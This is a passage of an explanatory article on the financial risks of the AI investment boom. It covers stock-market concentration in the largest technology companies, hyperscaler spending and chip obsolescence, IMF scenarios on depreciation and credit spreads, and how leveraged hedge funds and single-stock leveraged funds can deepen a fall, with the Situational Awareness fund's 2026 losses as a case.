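The group was never meant to measure exposure to AI, though it is convenient because its membership is widely known. Nvidia earns most of its money from AI chips, but Apple mainly sells phones, Tesla sells cars, Alphabet and Meta earn their money largely from advertising, and Amazon has a very large retail business. Fortune describes the seven companies' strategies as heavily dependent on AI, "Apple's perhaps excepted". Apple would lose less than Nvidia if AI spending collapsed, because people would still buy phones.

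The same news could move the companies' share prices in opposite directions. If someone found a way to run AI models with far fewer chips, Nvidia would lose sales, while Microsoft and Amazon could save a great deal on data centres. Assuming that all seven fall by 30 per cent together simplifies the arithmetic, but a real correction would probably be less even.

The group also leaves out many companies that depend on AI more than Apple does, such as Broadcom, which designs AI chips, and Oracle, which is spending heavily on data centres. Fortune reported in November 2025 that the ten largest companies made up 40 per cent of the S&P 500 and that all but one were technology companies, so the seven don't include all the largest technology companies.

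Neoclouds, the younger companies that rent out AI computing power, are much smaller, and their shares have little effect on the index. *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) reports that the IMF sees AI companies outside the hyperscalers, including neoclouds, as possible weak links because they carry more debt and earn less. A company's index weight measures how much shareholders would lose if it failed, but is a poor guide to which company is likely to fail first.

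An index of American companies also leaves out the Taiwanese and South Korean companies that make many of the processors and memory chips data centres need.

IMF staff also measure exposure without a list of companies, by estimating each stock market's beta, which is the percentage the market tends to move when a worldwide index of AI shares moves by 1 per cent. With a beta of 0.5, a market would typically fall by 5 per cent if AI shares fell by 10 per cent. 葛 reports that the staff found high betas in Asia's advanced economies and lower ones in the euro area, Britain and most emerging markets. Most of these betas had declined during 2026.

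Beta includes the effect of suppliers outside the Magnificent Seven. But it is based on past movements, and markets can move together for other reasons, such as a change in interest rates. A beta estimated in a calm year may also be too low for a crash, when investors often sell many kinds of shares at once. It also excludes what a country's investors own abroad, so a low beta offers only limited reassurance to those with large holdings of American shares.

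Estimates of how much of the stock market's rise is due to AI also depend on which companies are counted. Fortune attributes roughly 75 per cent of the S&P 500's gains since October 2022 to the Magnificent Seven. CaixaBank Research attributes to them 60 per cent of the increase in the index's market value since the launch of ChatGPT. The two periods begin only weeks apart, so the difference probably reflects the method of calculation. The Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* attributes around 80 per cent to "AI-related companies", a broader group, but only for 2025. All three estimates suggest the market's rise has been narrow. They do not show how much of it would disappear if hopes for AI faded, since some of these companies' gains came from advertising, shopping and ordinary software.

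### The case that profits explain the concentration

There is a good argument that the index is concentrated because a few companies earn a large share of American profits. An index weighted by market value should give a large weight to companies that earn a lot of money, and the companies driving the AI boom have had exceptional profit growth. On this view, cutting the seven back to 12 per cent of a portfolio would mean investing too little in some of the world's most successful businesses.

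Comparing the group's share of the index's value with its share of the index's profits would test the argument. If the seven earned 35 per cent of the profits, profits would fully explain their weight. Neither Vamvakidis and Wu nor 金融界 gives the group's share of profits, and the profit-margin forecasts in the October 2025 report are not enough to calculate it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the seven earn 25 per cent of the index's profits and make up 35 per cent of its value. Investors are then paying about 60 per cent more for each dollar of the seven's profits than for a dollar earned by the other companies. That could be reasonable if the seven are going to grow faster. If investors stopped believing this and valued the seven's profits at the same rate as the others', the seven would fall by about 38 per cent and the index by about 13 per cent, even if current profits and the prices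 of the other shares stayed the same.

Profits can justify much of the concentration and still leave a considerable risk. Even if a few companies earned 35 per cent of the index's profits, the index would depend on them continuing to earn that much. Some of those profits also come from spending by other companies in the group. When Microsoft or Meta buys Nvidia's chips, Nvidia records the sale as revenue immediately, while the buyer spreads the cost over several years. A surge in data-centre spending can therefore raise the group's combined profits well before anyone knows whether the data centres will pay for themselves.

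## What could stop the expected profits from arriving

Data centres pay for themselves only if customers eventually spend enough on AI to cover the cost of building and running them. Press accounts of the October 2026 report give three reasons why that might not happen. Hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run very large data centres and cloud services, may be buying more equipment than AI needs. The economic gains from AI may be smaller than expected. Courts may rule against AI companies.

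### AI may need less equipment

金融界 reports that IMF staff see growing evidence that AI could succeed without investment on the scale the hyperscalers are making. The article does not describe that evidence, but if engineers found a way to run a popular AI model on half as many chips, for example, analysts would probably lower their profit forecasts for chip makers within days.

Hyperscalers could save on future data centres, but they would still own the chips they had already bought. A new competitor could offer the same service with half the equipment and charge less. The hyperscalers would then have to lower their prices, while most of their costs would stay the same.

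Suppose a data centre has revenue of $40 million a year. It spends $10 million on electricity, staff and other running costs, and records $20 million of depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life. That leaves a profit of $10 million. If competition lowers prices by 20 per cent, revenue falls to $32 million and profit falls by 80 per cent, to $2 million.

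Many other companies depend on the hyperscalers' spending. In the April 2026 edition, IMF staff said that if the war in the Middle East slowed this investment, construction firms, power producers, chip developers and data-centre operators could all lose revenue at the same time. If a more efficient AI model led the hyperscalers to cut spending, the effect on these suppliers would be much the same.

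### The gains may be smaller than expected

If AI proves less useful than expected, the companies that pay for it would notice first. An insurer might use AI to process claims, find that employees have to check most of the results, and let the contract lapse. If many customers did the same, developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would earn less and rent less computing power. A data centre with a fifth of its capacity unsold would lose almost as much profit as one that cut its prices by a fifth, because it would save little except electricity.

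AI could also be very useful without being very profitable for the companies that sell it. The IMF's *Online Annex 1.6 Artificial Intelligence Stack and Balance Sheet Vulnerabilities* (2026), which accompanied the April edition, lists intense competition and unstable pricing among the reasons revenue might fall short. Electricity shortages and cybersecurity problems could limit how much companies can sell. Circular financing may also make current revenue look better than it is.

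The annex compares today's AI investment with the dot-com period, when companies invested heavily in fibre networks, server farms and undersea cables. The internet became very useful, but online shopping and advertising were not yet mature enough to bring in the revenue that investors expected. People worried relatively little about obsolescence then, since a cable that lay idle in 2001 could still carry traffic years later. An AI chip that lies idle for three years may have lost most of its value, so building too early could be a more expensive mistake this time.

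### Courts may rule against AI companies

According to 后, the October report warns in a single sentence that legal decisions on AI could harm financial markets, and it names no cases. How much a ruling reduced profits would depend on what the court ordered.

A court could find that a company trained its model on copyrighted books without permission. A single payment of $1 billion would reduce the company's value by about $1 billion. Licence fees of $1 billion a year would reduce it by about $25 billion, ignoring tax, if the company is valued at 25 times its annual profits, because investors are paying for many years of profits. An order to withdraw the model could reduce the company's value even more, since it would lose the model's revenue until it had trained a replacement.

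A ruling against one company could also lead analysts to raise their cost estimates for every company that trained its models in a similar way. But the largest companies can afford licence fees more easily than small competitors, so they might gain customers. A court ruling therefore seems less likely than the other two triggers to end the investment boom by itself, although it could move share prices suddenly.

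### How much the companies are spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026). Their plans for 2026 have since grown to up to $740 billion, about 80 per cent more than in 2025. Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). Some of this money is not for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses.

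IMF staff may have underestimated the boom in April. They expected hyperscalers to account for 70 per cent of $3.4 trillion in AI investment through 2029, or about $2.4 trillion. In the annex, they put the hyperscalers' capital spending at around $3 trillion, perhaps because that figure included spending unrelated to AI. The $3 trillion averages $750 billion a year from 2026 to 2029 for ten companies combined. Four of those companies now plan to spend almost that much in 2026.

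The staff's view of free cash flow, the cash a company has left after paying for its operations and investments, has also changed. In April they found that the major hyperscalers' earnings had kept pace with their spending and free cash flow was still high, but warned that earnings and cash might not be enough in later years. By October, Colliander reports, the IMF said free cash flow was shrinking quickly. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) reports that the building boom has made free cash flow negative at Alphabet and Meta.

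A company with negative free cash flow can still be very profitable. If its business brings in $100 billion of cash and it invests $110 billion, its free cash flow is minus $10 billion. But if the new equipment has a useful life of seven years, the company deducts only about $16 billion of the $110 billion from its profits in the first full year, as depreciation, and the rest later. Depreciation will therefore keep rising for several years even if the hyperscalers stop increasing their spending, and revenue will have to rise with it to keep profits from falling.

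Even before the latest increases, outside investors would probably have had to pay for much of the construction. A Morgan Stanley estimate from July 2025, which the April edition reproduced, put spending on data centres at $2.9 trillion through 2028. The hyperscalers' own cash flow would cover $1.4 trillion.

Vamvakidis and Wu do not compare this spending with the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison would be useful because much of that revenue comes from customers outside the AI industry. An AI developer that rents computing power from a hyperscaler, however, may be paying with money from investors, sometimes including the hyperscaler itself.

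### What the equipment has to earn

Suppose a company buys $100 billion of AI equipment and wants a return of 10 per cent a year. The equipment will be worthless at the end of its life, so the company needs to recover the original $100 billion as well as earn a return on it. If C is the cost, r the required return and n the number of years, the cash it needs each year is:

A = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

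If the equipment has a useful life of five years, the company needs $26.4 billion a year in cash after running costs such as electricity but before depreciation. If the equipment becomes obsolete in three years, the company needs $40.2 billion a year, about 50% more. The table also shows the profit left after depreciation.

| Useful life | Cash needed each year | Yearly depreciation | Yearly profit after depreciation |
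|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | $20.5bn | $14.3bn | $6.3bn |
| 5 years | $26.4bn | $20.0bn | $6.4bn |
| 3 years | $40.2bn | $33.3bn | $6.9bn |
| 2 years | $57.6bn | $50.0bn | $7.6bn |

To earn its 10 per cent in the three-year case, the company needs $110 billion after one year. It receives $40.2 billion, which leaves $69.8 billion to recover. At 10 per cent, this grows to $76.8 billion by the end of the second year, and the second payment of $40.2 billion reduces it to $36.6 billion. By the end of the third year, the remainder has grown to $40.2 billion, which the last payment covers.

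The company does badly if it discovers the shorter life too late. Suppose it sets its prices for a five-year life and receives $26.4 billion a year, but the equipment is worthless after three years. It gets back about $79 billion of its $100 billion, a return of roughly minus 11 per cent a year.

If half of the four companies' planned $740 billion went on equipment that lasted five years, they would need about $98 billion a year from it to earn a 10 per cent annual return. If the equipment lasted only three years, they would need about $149 billion a year. These figures cover one year's purchases and exclude the buildings.

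### The IMF's scenario for obsolete equipment

A company estimates how long its equipment will last, and an estimate that is too long makes its current profits look too high. In Box 1.4 of the April 2026 edition, IMF staff examined what would happen if the equipment of ten hyperscalers wore out sooner than their accounts implied. Seven are American (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) and three are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent).

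The staff estimated the current useful life of each company's property, plant and equipment by dividing its value by yearly depreciation, and the average was about seven years. Advanced chips, however, could become obsolete within two years. According to the annexes, some people think it could take one year or less, because Nvidia now releases a new generation of chips roughly every year and the older ones may be uneconomic for training the most advanced models.

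The gap between seven years and two does not show that the companies are exaggerating their profits, because property, plant and equipment includes buildings, which can last for decades. A company could correctly depreciate a building over thirty years and a chip over five, and report an average of seven or more. The IMF's scenario makes the severe assumption that all of this capital has a shorter life.

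In the main scenario, the useful life is three years instead of seven, and the companies' combined operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a percentage of revenue) falls by more than 9 percentage points. Companies use straight-line depreciation, recording the same cost each year. A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. The companies' fixed assets equal 46 per cent of their yearly revenue, so the yearly cost is 6.6 per cent of revenue when spread over seven years and 15.3 per cent over three, a difference of nearly 9 percentage points.

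The result depends heavily on how much equipment a company needs for each dollar of revenue, so the staff also tested two extreme cases. If fixed assets equalled a full year's revenue and lasted three years, depreciation would take about 33 per cent of revenue and wipe out the hyperscalers' entire operating margin. If fixed assets were 10 per cent of revenue, depreciation would take about 3 per cent. The present boom is moving the hyperscalers towards the first case unless their revenue grows as quickly as their equipment.

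To estimate the effect on debt, the staff assumed that hyperscalers would replace equipment as it wore out and borrow all the extra money needed. If the equipment lasted three years, their combined debt would rise from $800 billion to more than $1 trillion. The staff also estimated that the average price of credit default swaps, which insure lenders against default, would rise by around 60 basis points (0.6 percentage points), or $6,000 a year for every $1 million of debt insured. This is a substantial increase, since prices at the time ranged from 20 to 160 basis points.

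IMF's *Online Annex 1.9 Depreciation and Credit Spreads* (2026) sets out the model behind this estimate. The staff first work out the return on a company's productive assets after paying to replace whatever wears out. Shorter equipment lives mean more replacement and a lower return. The staff then use a model that the economist Robert Merton published in 1974, in which a company defaults if its assets are worth less than its debt when the debt falls due. The model measures how far the company is from that point:

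DD = [ln(V/D) + (μ − σ²/2)T] / (σ√T)

V is the market value of the company's assets, D its debt and T the number of years until the debt is due. σ measures how much the value of the assets fluctuates, and μ is their expected growth after an adjustment for risk. If the return on the assets falls by one percentage point, so does μ. The distance to default (DD) then shrinks, and the probability of default (p) rises. If L is the proportion of their money that lenders lose in a default, the extra yearly interest they need is:

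Spread = −(1/T) × ln(1 − L × p)

For a company whose assets are worth four times its debt, with σ at 30 per cent, μ at 4 per cent, five years until the debt is due and a loss of 60 per cent in a default, the spread is about 26 basis points. If equipment wears out faster and μ falls to zero, the spread roughly doubles to 51 basis points, although the company's debt has not changed. The annex does not state the values of T and L that IMF staff used, so readers cannot reproduce the 60 basis points.

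V includes the market value of the company's shares, which would fall in an AI correction, but only μ changes between scenarios in the annex's equations. The 60 basis points therefore appear to measure only the effect of shorter equipment lives. Borrowing costs could rise by more if share prices fell at the same time.

In other ways the staff made the scenario deliberately harsh. They left out the productivity gains that new chips may bring to companies, and the less demanding work that older chips can still do. They also assumed that hyperscalers would borrow all the money, though these companies could use their large cash flows or sell new shares. In April the staff regarded obsolescence mainly as a business risk, not an imminent threat to financial stability, but at that time they still judged the hyperscalers' free cash flow to be high.

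### How strong are the profits so far?

The best evidence against the pessimists is that AI companies have made a lot of money. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns* (2026), the October report distinguishes "core" AI companies from the rest. The journalist guesses that the core includes chip makers such as Nvidia and TSMC, and says that these companies have had record profits and have sold most of their production years in advance. The IMF may have meant a wider group, because in April its staff treated both hyperscalers and chip developers as the industry's most important companies.

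Chip makers' profits come largely from the hyperscalers' spending, so they are weak evidence that the chips will pay for themselves. The hyperscalers' profits are better evidence, although much of that money comes from their older businesses. Orders placed years in advance give chip makers some protection if the spending falls, but a customer in trouble may try to postpone or renegotiate them.

AI's abilities have also improved very quickly, which makes large future revenues more plausible than they were a year ago. Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026) that a committee of outside experts had that month accepted an AI-generated proof that solved half of one of the most famous open problems in mathematical physics. Few businesses need such proofs, but companies spend enormous sums on skilled employees, and AI companies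 could earn some of that money by selling systems with these abilities.

The price of AI is harder to interpret. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a test of AI ability has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

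If prices fell as fast as costs, customers would have to use 13 times as much AI of the same quality each year to keep the sellers' revenue constant. They might well do so, because many uses that are too expensive at 30 cents a question are worthwhile at a fraction of a cent. Customers may also spend their savings on better models, whose developers can charge more. When better software lowers costs, existing chips can do more work, which partly offsets the risk that they become obsolete. Falling costs could therefore lead to either a much larger market or a price war, depending on how quickly demand grows and how many companies can offer a model of similar quality.

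Evidence from AI's customers is less encouraging. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey reported that 37 per cent of the companies it surveyed said AI had affected their operating profit. That share had not risen, although the technology had improved considerably. The figure does not measure the size of the effect, and a few companies with very large gains could support a lot of spending on AI. Companies may also need several years to reorganise their work around a new technology.

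Customers' profits can also stay flat even when AI works well. If every insurer uses it to process claims more cheaply, competition may force them all to lower their premiums and pass most of the benefit to policyholders. Each insurer would still have to pay for AI to keep up, but it would have good reason to look for the cheapest model that could do the job. If prices keep falling at the present rate, that model could cost far less within a year.

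## How borrowing would deepen a fall

If AI profits disappointed investors, AI shares would fall even if nobody had borrowed to buy them. Debt can make the fall larger because it forces investors to sell when they would rather wait. IMF staff see debt growing among AI companies, among hedge funds and other investors who buy shares with borrowed money, and in funds that offer small savers a leveraged bet on a single company. A fall in prices would affect these borrowers at very different speeds. A hedge fund may have to sell shares within hours, while a company that has sold a ten-year bond owes nothing extra when its share price drops.

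### What AI companies owe

Hyperscalers now issue 10 per cent of the world's new investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1 per cent in 2024, as Stan reports from the October 2026 edition. These are bonds that rating agencies consider fairly unlikely to default, rated BBB− or better on S&P's scale. The percentage covers only newly sold bonds, so a company that had hardly borrowed before can account for a lot of this year's bonds and still have little debt in total.

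Eufinger and Sakasai (2026), writing for the Spanish business school IESE, put AI-related debt much higher, at roughly 30 per cent of the net new supply of investment-grade bonds in US dollars. The two figures can both be right, because net supply subtracts the old bonds that companies repay. Suppose companies sell $100 billion of bonds in a year and repay $70 billion of old ones, so net supply is $30 billion. If AI companies sell $10 billion of the new bonds and repay only $1 billion, they account for 10 per cent of gross issuance and 30 per cent of net issuance. Eufinger and Sakasai also count only dollar bonds, and include AI-related borrowers other than hyperscalers.

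Hyperscalers' yearly bond sales had passed $100 billion by the end of 2025, more than three times the average of the previous five years, according to Eufinger and Sakasai. According to International Finance's *AI-related debt issuance up for massive surge in 2026, says Morgan Stanley* (2026), Morgan Stanley counted nearly $236 billion of AI-related debt issued worldwide in the first five months of 2026, about four times as much as in the same months of 2025, and expected nearly $570 billion for the full year.

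Bond figures also leave out some of the borrowing. A hyperscaler can have a separate company borrow from private credit funds to build a data centre, and then rent the building from it. The loan does not appear among the hyperscaler's debts, although it has promised to pay the rent that services the loan. Eufinger and Sakasai say this off-balance-sheet credit is growing fast.

A company whose investment exceeds the cash from its business needs new loans every year, and these may be harder to get after its shares fall. Existing bondholders cannot demand early repayment just because the share price has dropped, but investors can refuse to lend more. Suppose a hyperscaler plans to spend $150 billion next year, expects $110 billion from its business and intends to borrow the other $40 billion. If investors lose confidence and lend only $20 billion, the company may have to cut its spending by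 $20 billion, and its suppliers would lose that much in orders. The hyperscaler could sell new shares instead, but after a correction it would have to sell more of them to raise the same amount.

Neoclouds, with their heavier debts and smaller profits, are less able to absorb setbacks. For example, a neocloud with debts of $10 billion and a yearly profit of $200 million would lose all of that profit if it had to replace its loans at an interest rate 2 percentage points higher, because its yearly interest bill would rise by $200 million. A hyperscaler with ten times the debt and a yearly profit of $100 billion would lose only 2 per cent of its profit from the same change.

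Heavy borrowing by AI companies can also make loans more expensive for others. GlobalCapital's *All eyes on the hyperscalers* describes European companies worrying about an autumn surge of American technology bonds. The hyperscalers' spreads had widened, and other borrowers feared investors would demand a higher yield from them too. Randall (2026), in *IMF warns bond yields face disorderly spike on debt and AI risks*, reports that IMF staff think long-dated AI bonds are also adding to upward pressure on US government bond yields, although they do not appear to be the main cause.

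### Investors who buy shares with borrowed money

For professional investors, the IMF adds hedge funds' gross equity positions to margin loans and divides the total by the advanced economies' annual output. Colliander reports that this ratio has risen from 10 per cent to about 15 per cent since 2024. The advanced economies produce very roughly $70 trillion a year, so 15 per cent is somewhat over $10 trillion.

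A gross position adds bets on falling prices to bets on rising ones. Suppose a hedge fund owns $100 million of Nvidia shares and has sold short $80 million of a rival's shares, meaning it has borrowed and sold them in the hope of buying them back for less. Its gross position is $180 million, but its net position is only $20 million. If both shares fall by 10 per cent, the fund loses $10 million on Nvidia and gains $8 million on the rival.

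Margin loans are loans from brokers to investors, with the investors' shares as collateral. The IMF's measure therefore adds the value of some investors' holdings to the debts of others, so the total measures neither how much investors have borrowed nor how much they could lose. If a hedge fund buys shares with a margin loan, the purchase may also be counted twice, unless IMF staff removed the overlap.

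Rising share prices also account for some of the increase. If hedge funds' positions were worth 10 per cent of output, and share prices then rose by 30 per cent and output by 8 per cent, the measure would reach 12 per cent without any new purchases. Share prices have risen a lot since 2024, so the jump from 10 to 15 per cent probably overstates how much more investors have chosen to borrow. The increase still matters because gross positions indicate how much hedge funds might have to trade if their lenders wanted money back. A fund that has to shrink sells the shares it owns and buys back the ones it sold short, so even a well-hedged fund can disturb prices.

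### How a fall in prices forces investors to sell

Suppose an investor holds shares worth 100, bought with 40 of their own money and a loan of 60. Their leverage, the value of the shares divided by the investor's own money, is 2.5. The share price then falls by 15 per cent.

| | Shares | Loan | Own money | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 60 | 40 | 2.5 |
| After a 15% fall | 85 | 60 | 25 | 3.4 |
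| After selling 22.5 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 25 | 2.5 |

The 15 per cent fall comes entirely out of the investor's own money, leaving them with 25. With leverage of 2.5, they can now hold only 62.5 of shares, so they have to sell 22.5, more than a quarter of their remaining shares, and use the proceeds to repay part of the loan.

In general, if V is the value of the shares before the fall, L the leverage and r the size of the fall as a fraction, the investor must sell:

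Sale = (L − 1) × r × V

With no borrowing, L is 1 and the investor does not have to sell anything. At leverage of 2.5, the sale is 1.5 × 0.15 × 100 = 22.5. At leverage of 5, the same fall requires a sale of 60.

Leverage in the example rose from 2.5 to 3.4 even though the investor borrowed no more money. Valentina Bruno, a finance professor at American University, warned at a discussion of the IMF's research that "leverage that looks perfectly manageable right now" can become dangerous overnight (Peck, 2026, *IMF paper warns of hedge fund risks*). A lender who checks a fund's leverage only when share prices are high will underestimate it.

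Some lenders allow the investor's stake to fall below the original ratio before they make a margin call. If the limit is 25 per cent of the value of the shares, the investor above still has a stake of 29 per cent after a 15 per cent fall, and reaches the limit only after a 20 per cent fall. Generous limits prevent forced sales in small corrections, but in a large one many investors may reach the limit together, with less of their own money left to absorb further losses.

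The effect on the market depends on how many shares leveraged investors own and how easily others can buy them. Suppose that such investors, all with leverage of 2.5, own 10 per cent of a company, and that the share price drops by 2 per cent whenever they sell 1 per cent of the company's shares. After an initial fall of 15 per cent, their forced sales push the price down by about another 5 per cent, which leads to further, smaller rounds of sales. The total fall is about 21 per cent. If the same investors owned 15 per cent of the company, it would be about 25 per cent. The 2 per cent price response is an assumption, and it could be much larger in a panic or close to zero if buyers with cash were waiting.

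A shock in the bond market could start the same process. Funds often give lenders government bonds as collateral, and Vamvakidis and Wu warn that higher yields would reduce the value of those bonds. If yields rose from 4 to 5 per cent, a fund that had pledged $100 million of ten-year bonds might have to find another $8 million. It could sell AI shares to raise the money, even if nothing had changed at any AI company.

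### Small savers and leveraged funds

A saver can also make a leveraged bet without taking out a loan, by buying a fund designed to return a multiple of the daily return on a share or index. If the share rises by 3 per cent in a day, a fund with a multiple of two should rise by 6 per cent before costs. The fund does the borrowing, usually through derivatives with a bank. Its investors never receive a margin call and cannot lose more than they put in.

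According to Colliander, the share of leveraged funds that track a single stock has risen from 16 to 28 per cent since 2024, because small savers have used them for leveraged exposure to AI shares. If the IMF weights the funds by their assets, $28 of every $100 in leveraged funds now follows an individual company, and most of the rest follows an index or some other basket. The single-stock share would rise even if all leveraged funds shrank, as long as the single-stock ones shrank proportionally less.

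These funds have to trade every day to keep their promise. A fund with $10 billion of savers' money and a multiple of two needs $20 billion of exposure to the share. If the share falls by 10 per cent, the exposure shrinks to $18 billion and the savers' money to $8 billion. The fund now needs only $16 billion of exposure for the next day, so it must sell $2 billion. If A is the savers' money before the fall and L the multiple, then:

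Sale = L(L − 1) × r × A

This is the same formula as the margin investor's, because the holding is worth L times the savers' money. The sale grows quickly with the multiple. The formula also applies to inverse funds, which have negative multiples and gain when the share falls. That gain increases an inverse fund's assets, so it has to sell more shares short to keep its bet in proportion to them.

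| Multiple (L) | Sale by a $10bn fund after a 10% fall |
|---|---|
| 1 | $0 |
| 2 | $2bn |
| 3 | $6bn |
| −1 | $2bn |
| −2 | $6bn |

After a rise, all these funds except the ordinary one have to buy. Their trades therefore push the share price further in the direction it has already moved, up or down, and they have to trade by the end of the day. Most funds adjust their derivatives instead of selling shares themselves, but the bank on the other side of the contract usually owns shares to protect itself and sells the ones it no longer needs.

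A sale of $2 billion would hardly affect an index of 500 large companies, but a much smaller sale could move the price of a single company's shares. If a fund with $1 billion and a multiple of two follows a company with $1 billion of shares traded on a normal day, a 10 per cent fall in the share price forces the fund to sell $200 million, a fifth of that day's trading. The move from index funds to single-stock funds therefore makes forced sales more dangerous even if the total amount in leveraged funds stays the same.

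Savers can cancel the effect by buying after the fall. If they add $1 billion to the $10 billion fund, which is now worth $8 billion, it has $9 billion and needs $18 billion of exposure, which it already holds. Many small investors have bought during recent falls. But if savers withdraw $1 billion instead, the fund has to sell $4 billion, so these funds are most dangerous when savers withdraw money after a fall.

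The IMF had already said in its April 2026 edition that leveraged exchange-traded funds and option sellers could amplify swings in share prices. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, say $90. A bank that has sold such an option can lose money if the share drops below $90. To protect itself, it often sells shares as the price falls toward that level, so its selling, like that of the leveraged funds, is a response to falling prices.

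### The near-collapse of Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee in his mid-twenties, leads Situational Awareness, the hedge fund the IMF used as its example. The fund had gathered well over $20 billion in about two years, according to *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness's Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) in the Wall Street Journal. Other investors followed its trades closely, and some considered Aschenbrenner an oracle on AI.

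The fund had borrowed from banks to enlarge its bets on companies that supply the AI boom, including the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Sandisk, the neocloud Nebius, and Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells. These companies are in different industries and countries, but all depend on the construction of data centres. In July 2026 investors became worried about the cost of that construction and about higher interest rates, and shares in all four plunged.

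Situational Awareness's lenders made margin calls, so the fund had to raise cash by selling shares or persuading investors to put in more money. By 30 July it had sold most of its share portfolio to Citadel, Ken Griffin's investment firm. According to Zuckerman and colleagues, Citadel bought only the part that the fund had financed with loans. Peck adds that Citadel paid less than the market price.

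The fund lost 67 per cent in July, according to 钛媒体's *对冲基金巨头7月遭受重创，AI股票大跌带来冲击*. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026) puts the loss at 65 per cent after fees for the whole third quarter, so investors had recovered very little by the end of September. With leverage of 2.5, a fall of about 27 per cent in share prices is enough to cause a 67 per cent loss, whereas an investor without debt would lose that much only if the shares fell by two-thirds.

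A forced seller also has to accept a poor price when the market is already down, whereas an owner who can wait can refuse it. If the fall has raised a fund's leverage to 3.4, as in the earlier example, selling everything at a 10 per cent discount costs its investors 34 per cent of the money they have left.

Other funds with similar bets lost less. 钛媒体 reports that the main technology fund of Whale Rock Capital Management fell by 21.7 per cent in July, which wiped out about half of its gains for the year, and that an AI fund run by Altimeter Capital Management fell by 11 per cent. The funds may have owned different shares, so leverage may not explain the whole gap. But the smaller losses suggest that funds that had borrowed less or spread their money more widely could survive a bad month for AI shares.

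The companies' shares rose on the day news of the sale came out, possibly because other investors had been expecting the fund to sell in the open market and had held back from buying, or had sold first. If so, the threat of forced sales had depressed prices before most of the sales took place. The shares may also have been due for a recovery after such a steep fall.

There was no wider crisis in July. Christian Lundblad, a finance professor at the University of North Carolina, said there was "nothing wrong with losses" and that investors who make excessive bets should sometimes suffer for them. That fits what happened in July, when one fund was in trouble, a much larger firm had money to spend, and the two could agree on a price in private.

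### What IMF staff found about hedge funds

Chapter 2 of the October 2026 edition examines whether such cases are part of a pattern. Andrea Deghi, Taneli Mäkinen, Mahvash Qureshi and Felix Suntheim of the IMF used data going back to 1990 on more than 25,000 hedge funds in 78 countries. The funds' gross assets, which include those bought with borrowed money, rose from $3.9 trillion in early 2013 to $12.6 trillion in early 2026.

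Peck calculates from the IMF's data that $7.7 trillion of this came from borrowing. The other $4.9 trillion or so was investors' own money, which makes the average leverage about 2.6, close to that of the investor in the worked example. But the average includes both funds that borrow little and funds that trade government bonds with far more leverage than anyone could get for shares.

Including derivatives, hedge funds' gross notional exposure rose from $13 trillion in 2013 to $42.2 trillion in early 2026. Notional exposure is a contract's face value. A fund that agrees to bear the gains and losses on $100 million of shares has a notional exposure of $100 million, even if it has put down only $20 million. An opposite contract for the same amount would cancel the risk but raise the gross total to $200 million. The $42.2 trillion is therefore far more than hedge funds could lose. It is more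 useful as a guide to how many contracts they and their banks would have to unwind in a crisis.

The staff then compared shares by how crowded they were, meaning the extent to which hedge funds held similar positions in them. *Crowded hedge fund trades can deepen market falls, IMF research finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that during market stress, the most crowded shares were about 10 percentage points more volatile than the least crowded, and their falls from peak to trough were 4 percentage points deeper. Shares also fell further if their owners were more leveraged, or if those owners' investors tended to withdraw money at the same time. Leverage and crowding together had a stronger effect than either alone.

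A difference of 4 points is fairly small. If the least crowded shares fell by 30 per cent, the most crowded would fall by 34 per cent. Whatever caused the crisis would do most of the damage, and hedge funds would make it somewhat worse. The comparison may exaggerate their effect, since they tend to buy volatile companies whose shares might have fallen further anyway. But the result is an average over many shares and several crises, most of them before the AI boom. Hedge funds' holdings have become more alike since 2022, especially among the biggest funds, so the past may be a poor guide to how a crowded AI share would behave now.

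Withdrawals can force hedge funds to sell shares, much as margin calls do. Knab (2026), in *Hedge fund gross assets tripled to $13tn since 2013 IMF says*, lists withdrawals, leverage and crowding as the ways hedge funds can amplify stress. A fund with 100 of shares, funded by 40 of investors' money and 60 of loans, has leverage of 2.5. If investors withdraw 4, the fund must sell 10 of shares to keep its leverage at that level, using 4 to pay the investors and 6 to reduce its loans. Investors who see a fund lose money in July may ask for their money back in August, so these sales can come after the margin calls have ended. Many funds limit how quickly investors can leave, which slows the sales.

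Losses can also reach the prime brokers, the large banks that lend to hedge funds and arrange their derivatives. Randall reports that when hedge fund returns rose or fell by about 2 percentage points, prime brokers' returns moved 1.4 points in the same direction that month. The link is close, but banks and hedge funds can also lose money together because the same bad news affects both.

Much of the growth in hedge funds is unrelated to AI. Their share of the market for US government bonds rose from about 4 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2025, largely because of a trade that exploits gaps between the price of a bond and the price of a contract to deliver it later. The gaps are so small that the trade is worthwhile only with heavy borrowing. If a fund puts up $2 of its own money for every $100 of bonds and its lender then asks for $4, the fund has to put up twice as much or sell half the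 bonds. A fund that has just lost its spare cash on AI shares may have to sell, so a fall in technology shares could disturb the bond market.

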